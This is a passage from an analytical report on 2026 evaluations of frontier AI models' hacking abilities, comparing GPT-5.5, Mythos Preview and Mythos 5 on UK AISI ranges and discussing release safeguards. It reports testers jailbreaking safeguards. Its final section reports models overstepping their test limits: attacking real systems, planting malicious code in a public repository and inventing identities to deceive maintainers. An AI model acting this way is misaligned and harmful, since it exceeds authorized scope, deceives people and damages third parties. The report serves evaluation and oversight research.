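| Carlini and colleagues: zero-days in real software | Not stated |

The choice of version explains part of the public argument about whether Mythos Preview was special. Some commentators said it was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI found that the early version was indeed close to GPT-5.5. The partners' version was clearly ahead, but its lead was hard to see at first because several benchmarks were nearly saturated.

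The range results alone do not show how much better the newer checkpoint was. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as three successes against six would appear about 37% of the time. On Cooling Tower, Epoch AI gives a score of zero out of ten for every model except the newer checkpoint, which succeeded three times. A gap that large would appear by chance about 21% of the time. The newer checkpoint was probably stronger, since it did better on both ranges and on Epoch AI's wider set of benchmarks.

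In the system card, Anthropic cited the model's failure on the outside testers' industrial range as a limit on how large its improvement could be. If that range was Cooling Tower, this part of the card was out of date the day it was published, because UK AISI later found that the version partners received that day could complete Cooling Tower about a third of the time. Anthropic did state that the outside testers had used an early version, but did not warn that the final one might do better on these ranges.

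The main limit on UK AISI's conclusion remained after the newer results, because both ranges were still undefended and the model still started with access to the network. However, the model finished Cooling Tower, which answered one question left open in April by showing that it could both cross the ordinary network and complete the industrial part of the attack.

### Cyber time horizons

The May post also placed Mythos Preview in a longer trend, using a measure UK AISI calls a cyber time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability, in this case 80%. For example, UK AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. This means the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself takes, provided the tasks resemble the institute's own and the model has 2.5 million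 tokens for each.

To calculate a horizon, UK AISI assigns each of its self-contained hacking tasks a human completion time. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then looks at how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that rate is 80%. UK AISI leaves its cyber ranges out of the calculation because it has only two.

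Between November 2025 and February 2026, UK AISI shortened its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from about eight months to 4.7 months. At the new rate, the horizon would multiply by almost six in a year, rather than by about 2.8.

The faster estimate starts from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. It does not depend on any single model, since leaving out each one in turn gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. UK AISI calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's tests of general software work.

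Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend because they succeeded on almost all of the longest tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more in every attempt, despite the limit of 2.5 million tokens. A horizon is hard to estimate unless a model's success rate falls below 80% within the test, and these models' rates hardly fell. The longest task was 12 hours, so UK AISI could tell that their horizons were long but not how long, and its estimates had very wide upper margins.

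Six tasks are also a small sample, and UK AISI had timed humans on only a few of them. If those six suit AI systems unusually well, the horizons would be too high. But the token limit holds scores down. UK AISI kept the limit so that new and old models would face the same conditions, and said that without it, success rates would be too high to calculate horizons.

UK AISI did not identify a cause for the jump and said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these cyber skills, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, other developers' models would probably gain similar skills as they improve, and GPT-5.5's results fit this.

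Newer models also make better use of large token budgets. UK AISI says that until recently, giving a model more tokens rarely changed its result, because the model would lose track of its work or fail to recover from a mistake. In its later study of computing power, UK AISI found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best models from about two hours to 14 hours. The trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger limit. The doubling time therefore depends partly on the token limit UK AISI chose, and the published figures probably understate how fast the best models were improving for users who could afford to run them longer.

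### Which of Anthropic's claims the institute's evidence supports

UK AISI's results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance on Opus 4.6. They also support its claim that the model could carry out a complete attack on a small, weakly defended network, although Anthropic's evidence for this probably came from UK AISI. The results only partly support the claim that the model could find and exploit flaws without human help, because the institute had built the test systems to be vulnerable.

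UK AISI did not test the claim at the center of Anthropic's decision, that the model could find serious unknown flaws in widely used software. A CTF challenge always contains something to find and gives a clear signal of success. In real software, a model may search well-tested code that contains no useful flaw, or report one that does not exist. Solving 73% of expert-level CTF challenges makes Anthropic's claim more believable, but it does not show how many flaws the model can find in a real browser or how serious they are.

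UK AISI's April tests measured what the model could do in a setup that specialists had built, not how much it helped people with different levels of skill. They therefore also leave open whether beginners can use the model to do serious harm. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. But those engineers were still technical people at an AI company, with free access to the model.

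The institute later did some work on real systems. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that a frontier model had found a serious weakness in the institute's own cloud platform for less than £150 in tokens. An ordinary user could have chained five steps to reach other users' data. The cause was a configuration mistake, not a flaw in widely used software. UK AISI also took part in a government pilot. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* reports that teams in the pilot used frontier models to find vulnerabilities in public government code. Both exercises make it more plausible that skills measured in simulations carry over to real systems, but neither checked Anthropic's list of zero-days.

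The best outside evidence on real software comes from the partners and from public records. Epoch AI found that the number of newly recorded high-severity and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human security researchers, though it said the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The Decoder reported that the security company XBOW found the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, but that giving a cheaper model more time often worked as well or better for less money.

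The rise in recorded flaws does not prove that Mythos Preview was much better at finding them. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The startup AISLE said that some small, freely available models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. The results were also less impressive on curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw there and reported four others that were not real.

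Epoch AI assessed exploit development and vulnerability discovery separately, whereas Anthropic had described them together. It judged the model a clear advance in developing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It thought earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that the main gains there were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered. This is the most convincing reading of the public evidence. But the seven-month estimate is not independent of UK AISI's work, because Epoch AI included the institute's CTFs and The Last Ones in its calculation.

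Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview would do little to stop attackers from finding flaws if earlier models could already find many of them. It would do more to stop attackers from turning those flaws into working attacks, where the evidence of a jump is strongest. The Decoder noted that some critics dismissed the restriction as overblown or a publicity move. UK AISI's results count against that view, since a model that can take over a weakly defended network by itself would be useful to criminals, who can choose the easiest targets. The results do not show that restricting access was the only reasonable response, because UK AISI did not test how well stronger safeguards would have worked in a general release.

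## OpenAI GPT-5.5, April 2026

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 30 April, UK AISI reported that the two models did about equally well in its tests. By then anyone could use GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, while Anthropic had given only about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview.

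### UK AISI's results

UK AISI used a suite of 95 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks in four difficulty tiers, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It built the harder tasks with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. These tasks cover reverse engineering, attacking cryptography, exploiting several kinds of memory flaw, and unpacking disguised malware. OpenAI gave the institute two pre-release checkpoints, one that it described as representative of the launch version and one that refused fewer cyber requests.

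Only the expert tasks, the top tier, were still useful for distinguishing the best models. GPT-5.5 scored 99% on practitioner tasks, and every leading model had been solving all the basic tasks since at least February. On expert tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% (standard error 8.0 percentage points) and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6% (standard error 8.7).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included UK AISI's first results for GPT-5.5 a week before the institute published its own post. The institute had published its first results for Mythos Preview about two weeks before that post.

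| Model | Expert tasks, earlier figure | Expert tasks, 30 April | The Last Ones, earlier figure | The Last Ones, 30 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 71.4% | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | 73% | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 52.4% | None | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 48.6% | – | – |

The Last Ones is the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines on four subnetworks. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it, after Mythos Preview. Both models averaged about 22 steps with 100 million tokens per attempt. Like Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 failed the institute's industrial range, Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment.

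### Why the scores do not separate the two models

GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a gap of about three attempts. The scores and margins of error in OpenAI's card are consistent with 21 expert tasks. Five attempts at each would make 105 attempts per model, with 75 successes for GPT-5.5 and 72 for Mythos Preview.

If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(8.0² + 8.7²), or about 12 points, which is four times the gap. A task-by-task comparison would give a smaller error, but it would have to be much smaller for three attempts to matter. Even GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is only about one and a half standard errors by the same rough method.

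The range results are just as close. The two models completed The Last Ones five times in 20 combined attempts, and the three-to-two split is as even as five successes allow.

The scores also changed more between reports than they differed between models. GPT-5.5 gained about five successes on expert tasks between OpenAI's card and the 30 April post, while Mythos Preview lost about five between its first post and the 30 April one. On the earlier figures, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 73% to 67%, and OpenAI's card likewise ranks GPT-5.5 second among all models by average success rate on expert tasks.

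Neither The Decoder nor Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* explains why the score for Mythos Preview fell from 73% to 68.6%. A change of checkpoint is an unlikely cause, because UK AISI said in May that its earlier reports had not included its newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The institute may have run the tasks again, corrected some scores or changed a few tasks. Fresh runs alone could produce a shift of this size, because a model that solves many tasks on some attempts and fails them on others will rarely get the same total twice. The card's figures show this pattern for GPT-5.5, which solved 19 of the 21 tasks at least once in five attempts but succeeded in only two-thirds of all attempts.

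(One number invites confusion. The card also contains a score of 71.4%, but that is GPT-5.4's pass@5. GPT-5.5's pass@5 was 90.5%, the highest the institute had recorded.)

GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones rose again in May, to three successes in ten attempts. UK AISI attributed that score to GPT-5.5, but The Decoder named GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer safeguards, in its caption for the institute's chart. The extra success could be due to a different version or to chance.

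UK AISI's April tests found no difference between GPT-5.5 and the Mythos Preview checkpoint the institute had at the time. But the tests used only 21 tasks and ten attempts at a cyber range, so one model could have been moderately better without the results showing it.

### OpenAI's verdict

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High for cyber, as it had GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and judged it below Critical. Treating it as High was the easy part of the decision, because GPT-5.5 scored near the maximum on the three tests OpenAI had used for earlier models. The blogger thezvi reported in *GPT 5.5* that the model's score rose from 88% to 96% on professional CTFs and from 90% to 93% on CVE-Bench, the set of real web application flaws. On OpenAI's own cyber range, GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for GPT-5.3-Codex. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts.

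One of GPT-5.5's new passes was in a scenario with some defenses, which GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had both failed. The model had to break into a machine, find the network's detection rules there and use them to avoid setting off alarms. If it set off too many at once, it was locked out temporarily. UK AISI's ranges had no comparable defenses, so OpenAI's test was more realistic in this respect.

OpenAI relied on a test called VulnLMP because the older tests could no longer show how far a model was from Critical. The model gets the source code of widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, and can pursue many lines of investigation at once over several days. It has to choose where to look, build its own tools, discard misleading crashes and try to turn a real bug into an exploit. OpenAI counts a crash only as a lead. For stronger evidence, it requires a result that a separate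 checking system can reproduce.

GPT-5.5 found credible memory flaws in these programs. In some cases it gained limited control, such as reading or changing memory that should have been out of reach. It did not produce a complete, working exploit against any of the programs. OpenAI said the model searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads to pursue further and at turning crashes into something an attacker could control.

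This is reasonable evidence against the first route to Critical, which requires working zero-day exploits in many hardened systems without human help. A model that produced none in a test designed to elicit them is probably some way from producing many. But OpenAI did not say how many programs it tested, how long the runs were or how much computing power they used, and it described all its results as a lower bound. The finding also applies only to the model working by itself. GPT-5.5 lacked judgment about which bugs to pursue, and an experienced attacker could supply that.

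OpenAI's case that GPT-5.5 fell short on the second route, new attack strategies against hardened targets, is weaker. The model had passed nearly every scenario in OpenAI's test of complete attacks, but OpenAI pointed to its poor results in other tests at finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities. Attackers can often succeed without a new vulnerability, though, by using stolen passwords, configuration mistakes and unpatched software, and a new way of combining these could arguably count as a new strategy. To test this properly, OpenAI needed to run the model against a well-defended network, and it reported no such test.

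GPT-5.5 averaged 98% on Irregular's network attack challenges and 92% on its vulnerability research challenges, up from 86% and 72% for GPT-5.3-Codex. It averaged 54% on evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, compared with 53% for GPT-5.3-Codex. If Irregular's challenges had not changed much between the two tests, OpenAI's models had become much better at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection. This supports OpenAI's view that GPT-5.5 was not ready for hardened targets.

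Irregular also supported the High rating, in terms close to OpenAI's definition. It believed that the model might remove some bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 solved seven of the 11 long attack scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, with an average success rate of 26%, compared with five scenarios and 9% for GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview's average was 29%, according to figures that Epoch AI collected, so it and GPT-5.5 were close on this test too.

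### What the card reports from the institutes

Unlike the o1 and GPT-5.3-Codex cards, the GPT-5.5 card includes UK AISI's capability scores, with margins of error and token limits. It also includes the institute's conclusion that GPT-5.5 may be able to attack small company networks by itself if they have weak security and the attacker already has access. OpenAI kept the caveats that the test ranges lacked defensive tools, so the results may overstate the model's ability against defended networks, and that the model was still improving at the token limit, so the results may understate what it could do with more tokens.

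The card's section on CAISI is much less precise. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on a set of CTFs and a vulnerability discovery test, both automated, but OpenAI gave no scores, so readers cannot tell how large the gains were. CAISI's experts also worked with the model directly and saw a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex in finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and choosing targets. They mostly used the launch version and switched to the version with fewer refusals when the launch version declined to help.

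"Marginal" suggests a smaller improvement than UK AISI and Irregular measured. The tests may have measured different things. An expert working alongside a model does much of the planning, so a model that has become better at working alone may not seem much more useful. CAISI's later test of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, also suggests that GPT-5.5 was a real improvement over models from the start of the year. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and less capable than GPT-5.5.

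The institutes' results fit OpenAI's High rating but don't show whether the model was below Critical. UK AISI built its ranges around unpatched software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords, which are all common in real networks, but not around unknown flaws in hardened systems. Even a perfect score on The Last Ones would not have made a model Critical under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI did not cite the institutes' findings when it explained why GPT-5.5 was below Critical.

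### Two ways to release a model

Both companies gave some users more cyber help than others, but OpenAI also offered a version to the public.

| | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Access, with blocks on the riskiest cyber help | No access |
| Vetted users | Fewer blocks, depending on the level of vetting | About 40 organizations at first |
| Main protection | Refusals, automated blocking and action against accounts | Choice of partners, with monitoring that did not block requests |
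| Developer's written cyber threshold | High and Critical | None |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that would clearly enable harm, such as stealing passwords or deploying malware. It also added two automated monitors. A fast one checks whether a conversation is about cybersecurity and, if so, passes it to a slower one, which blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts whose activity repeatedly raises concerns. For GPT-5.5, it extended the blocking to help with large-scale automated vulnerability research and exploit chaining, which is also useful to defenders.

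People who need that help can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, which checks their identity and purpose. On 7 May OpenAI added a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The defenders could use it to hunt for bugs, study malware and write proofs that a bug was exploitable. OpenAI still blocked its use for stealing credentials or writing malware.

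Anthropic widened access more slowly. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that the company extended Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments in early June. The pace may not have been entirely Anthropic's choice, since Axios also cited a late April Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged the company not to broaden access, on national security grounds. Meanwhile, OpenAI was helping federal agencies, state and local governments and American allies sign up for its own program.

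### Whether the decisions were inconsistent

Critics of Anthropic could argue from UK AISI's scores that there was little point in keeping Mythos Preview from the public if GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking and anyone could use it. The Decoder drew roughly this conclusion and suggested that a shortage of computing power might explain the restriction better than safety did. An Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* called the threat from Mythos Preview "supposedly outsize". The security expert Schneier (2026) also pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available.

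Equal scores would not show whether OpenAI had released its model too freely or Anthropic had been too careful, though. Epoch AI noted that some skeptics pointed to the absence of a cyber catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch. That is some evidence that general release was tolerable, but it is weak after a few weeks, since attacks take time to prepare and victims don't always discover or report them. It is also weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had released the model without its blocks.

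Those blocks are the first reason the decisions may have been less inconsistent than they looked. UK AISI was measuring what the models could do, and one of the two GPT-5.5 checkpoints it tested had reduced refusals. As Digital Watch noted, the institute warned that its results did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get. The closest counterpart to the Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was therefore GPT-5.5-Cyber, to which OpenAI also restricted access. Both companies kept the model with the fewest safeguards from the public, but they differed over whether a version with more safeguards was safe enough to sell. In June Anthropic took a similar approach to OpenAI's with a later model, releasing one version with cyber safeguards for general use and keeping another for trusted partners. The April decisions probably differed partly because OpenAI considered its safeguards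 ready and Anthropic did not.

The companies also followed different rules. OpenAI could release a model rated High once its safeguards were good enough, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold and made its decision outside its scaling policy. Each company could therefore follow its own policy and reach a different decision from the same score. The different rules don't justify the different decisions, because a developer's policy doesn't change the damage an attacker can do with its model. If the two models and their safeguards had been equally good, at least one policy would have led to the wrong decision.

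UK AISI did not measure a more important difference between the models, which is their ability to write working exploits for unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could do this. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for the same ability and found promising leads but no complete exploit. In the post on GPT-5.5, thezvi rated Mythos Preview Critical and GPT-5.5 High on OpenAI's scale, arguing that GPT-5.5 was excellent at isolated tasks but could not plan and combine them as well as Mythos Preview. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi had already defended Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview, arguing that general access would have given attackers exploits for nearly all major software.

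The two developers used different software, budgets and standards of proof, and OpenAI required its evidence to pass an independent check, so their accounts are not a controlled comparison. Anthropic's public evidence also did not establish a Critical rating for Mythos Preview, since the model failed to exploit some of the flaws it found and most of the details were still secret. But if the accounts are even roughly right, the models differed most in the skill that mattered most to Anthropic's decision. The institute's CTFs are designed to be solvable, so they could easily have failed to reveal this difference.

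Later evidence supports this reading. The checkpoint in UK AISI's April comparison was apparently weaker than the version Anthropic's partners received, which Epoch AI judged much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 three months ahead of the trend and the partners' version seven months ahead, though the 90% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Critics who relied on the April scores therefore probably compared GPT-5.5 with a checkpoint that Anthropic was not offering to anyone.

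On balance, the charge of inconsistency is a weak criticism of Anthropic. Its model was probably more dangerous than GPT-5.5, and Anthropic did not yet have blocking safeguards it trusted for a general release. The comparison gives more reason to question OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.5, because that model was also capable enough to complete a network attack and the decision depended on its safeguards working.

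### A verdict that depends on safeguards

OpenAI reports that UK AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before the release. OpenAI says it then changed the safeguards, but that the institute could not verify that the final setup worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

OpenAI released the model anyway, after its Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. In support, OpenAI reported one test of the launch version. Outside testers had earlier tried to get forbidden cyber help from the model, and the launch version blocked every serious bypass that they had found and OpenAI had confirmed. This shows that OpenAI fixed the problems it knew about, but it is much weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop new attacks. thezvi expected that people as skilled as UK AISI's testers would need only modestly longer to get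 past the repaired version. That was a guess, but only a new test could have disproved it.

The missing check doesn't show that the repair failed, but it leaves OpenAI's verdict on its safeguards with much less outside support than its High rating for capability. Two governments and a private company had tested what GPT-5.5 could do, and their results fit that rating. OpenAI's conclusion that the launch safeguards were good enough rested on its own judgment and on tests it had organized. The only institute finding on whether the safeguards were good enough concerned a setup OpenAI had since replaced.

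How much this matters depends on who can get past the safeguards. OpenAI described its aim as adding friction for attackers, and friction can stop many unskilled people even if it doesn't stop experts. Experts usually need the model's help less, but Irregular found that GPT-5.5 could assist even highly skilled operators, and those operators are also the most able to supply the judgment the model lacked in VulnLMP. Once one expert has found a bypass and shared it, others can use it without the same skill.

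OpenAI could also ban accounts, so an attacker who got a few forbidden answers might lose access before completing a project that takes days. OpenAI did not say whether UK AISI's test covered bans, so the institute's finding may overstate how useful a bypass would have been in practice. Bans help less if attackers can open new accounts or divide the work among several.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, so the people most likely to attempt expert attacks had no account, and its automated blocking did not have to withstand such attacks. But a partner's employee could still misuse the model, or someone could steal a partner's login, and both risks grew as Anthropic expanded access from about 40 organizations to more than 200. The restriction also denied the model to many defenders who could have used it well, whereas OpenAI could give them at least limited help immediately.

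A safeguard test also goes out of date faster than a capability test. UK AISI's capability scores for GPT-5.5 remain informative as long as the checkpoint it tested resembles the released model. But OpenAI can strengthen or weaken its monitors and account rules at any time, and it said it expected to keep refining them. An outside check before release would have covered only the first version of these safeguards, and UK AISI would have needed continuing access to check later ones. OpenAI said it remained committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards, but it set no date for a retest and did not make the general release wait for one.

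## Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and later models of 2026

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic released a slightly stronger model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing. Both versions have the same weights, so tests of Mythos 5 also show what Fable 5 could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

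### How Fable differs from Mythos

Fable 5 screens for cyber work in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

Anthropic concluded that, with its safeguards, Fable 5 gives no more cyber help than Opus 4.8. In one hacking test the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model had already done some of the work. The conclusion also holds only for people who can't get past the safeguards.

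Anthropic gave UK AISI the final launch version of these safeguards to attack, a check the institute had not managed to complete for GPT-5.5. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single harmful questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete long task. Testing was still going on when Anthropic released the model.

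Anthropic described its safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts produced two successes, both on simpler tasks. But contestants attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards, and they could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. UK AISI's specialists worked on the real system and got further in a few days. An automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5 and 57% against Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. Anthropic's description seems fair for long automated attacks but too strong for single questions.

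### The June verdict on Mythos 5

Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever evaluated on cyber tasks, far ahead of Opus 4.8 but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Most of its scores fit that description:

| Anthropic's test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average stages completed, out of 16 | 10.75 | 9.90 | 5.56 |
| OSS-Fuzz: caused a memory crash or better | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
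| CyberGym: triggered the described flaw | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| Firefox 147: wrote a full exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

ExploitBench gives the model known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code, and counts how many stages toward a full exploit the model completes. In OSS-Fuzz, an internal test named after a Google project, the model must find flaws in up-to-date open-source software with no hint of what they are.

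Only the Firefox test shows a large gap between the two Mythos models, 88% against 71% over 250 attempts, which chance is unlikely to explain. But in April nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes on this test relied on the same two flaws, so the gap may reflect more reliable use of a few bugs rather than a broad gain in skill.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still had no cyber threshold. Anthropic instead based its verdict on its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets Californian and European AI rules and has two cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but depends on people to complete large-scale operations. A Tier 2 model conducts complete operations autonomously, with "novel offensive capability development" and "adaptive persistence". Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but still added the new blocks to Fable 5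 because the scores were so high.

The tiers don't clearly place a model that, like Mythos 5, completes small attacks by itself with known methods. The word "novel" is also awkward for Anthropic, because its researchers had reported in April that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws, and Mythos 5 matched or beat that model across Anthropic's internal tests. Mythos 5 stays in Tier 1 only if "novel" means inventing new kinds of attack, not finding new flaws with familiar techniques. That reading is defensible, but Anthropic did not state it in the card.

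### UK AISI's findings on Mythos 5

Anthropic published UK AISI's capability findings under the institute's name, which it had not clearly done for Mythos Preview. The institute tested early checkpoints, while Anthropic's scores came from the final version.

UK AISI found Mythos 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview. The two did comparably on expert-level tasks, and Mythos 5 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in six of ten attempts, as did the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 did not complete the industrial range, Cooling Tower, which Mythos Preview had completed in three of ten attempts. That difference could be due to chance, and UK AISI drew no strong conclusion from it.

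The institute also introduced a range called "Doing Life", which resembles The Last Ones but has some basic defenses, such as antivirus software on every machine. The range recorded alarms, but nothing acted on them. No model had got past step 21 of 23. Mythos 5 reached that step more consistently than the others, although Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average. UK AISI took these results as further evidence that models can get through a small network with ordinary security settings if nobody is defending it.

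These findings agree closely with Anthropic's "modestly above". They also fit a literal reading of Tier 1, because the ranges contain known kinds of weakness and have no defenders for a model to adapt to. For the same reason, tests on these ranges could not have shown that a model had reached Tier 2.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyber, the same rating it has given its models since GPT-5.3-Codex. UK AISI has published no capability test of the model, and no score from CAISI appears to be public either.

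*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, provides outside figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it uses as a baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on network attacks, 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 51% on evasion. GPT-5.5 had scored somewhat higher in all three categories. Irregular may have changed its challenges in between, so the lower figures don't show a decline, but they give no reason to think that GPT-5.6 Sol deserved a different rating from GPT-5.5.

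UK AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its cyber ranges in July 2026, but the results it published were about what the model did outside those ranges.

### Cyber tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, the developers and UK AISI disclosed that models had acted against real outside systems during cyber tests. There were several separate episodes:

| Disclosed | Whose test | Models | Internet access |
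|---|---|---|---|
| July | An evaluation of OpenAI models (the Hugging Face incident) | OpenAI models | None intended; the models broke out of a sealed environment |
| 30 July, with a fourth case later | Tests that an outside partner built for Anthropic | Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early Opus 4.6, an internal research model | Open by mistake |
| 4 August | UK AISI's own cyber ranges | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Open on purpose |
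| 4 August | Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | OpenAI models | Open by mistake |

Anthropic did not name its partner. It was probably Irregular, because OpenAI said Irregular had reported related incidents involving other labs in the same testing environment. In both companies' cases, a fictional target happened to share its name with a real one, and a model attacked the real one.

Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes the partner cases. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 placed harmful code in a public software repository, real systems installed it, and the model used what it gained to enter a security company's database. The internal research model broke into other organizations' systems but stopped when it identified them as real. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts, where it found the first three cases. Anthropic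 later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing of similar severity beyond the four cases.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges between 25 and 28 July. In ten of these runs, the institute found 19 actions against real people and organizations. In the worst sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainers to accept it. One maintainer spotted the code and refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the incident within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

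Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. If the runs had been independent, a split of runs this uneven would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. They were not independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol used something another company's agent had left behind. The figures suggest that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behavior, but they don't show by how much.

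### What the testers had authorized

UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker might. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It called the 19 actions unsanctioned but accepted that it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the institute listed this omission among five possible contributing factors.

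OpenAI (2026) gave a somewhat fuller account in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. The task prompt named the simulated networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of bounds, but it did not specify how the agents could use the open internet.

The two accounts are compatible, but OpenAI's makes the missing instruction seem a weaker excuse, because an agent with a list of permitted targets has some reason to think it is not allowed to attack anyone else. The missing instruction could explain why an agent opened accounts with outside services, but it is a poor explanation for why one tried to deceive strangers into accepting harmful code.

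There was also some disagreement about what the developers had agreed to. A source told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*) that the parties had not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and had different expectations of tests with internet access. UK AISI described its settings as common practice in frontier evaluations. In its public statement, Anthropic blamed nobody and called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. The programmer Willison (2026) more bluntly held the institute responsible, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies".

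In the partner tests, by contrast, Anthropic's prompts contained a false statement that the models had no internet access, and did not list which systems were in scope. The prompts were therefore less clear about targets than UK AISI's, and they gave the models a reason to doubt that what they saw was real.

### What the models understood

UK AISI said it could not be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and that the evidence so far was mixed. OpenAI said that in the Irregular case the model had mistaken a real website for part of the exercise.

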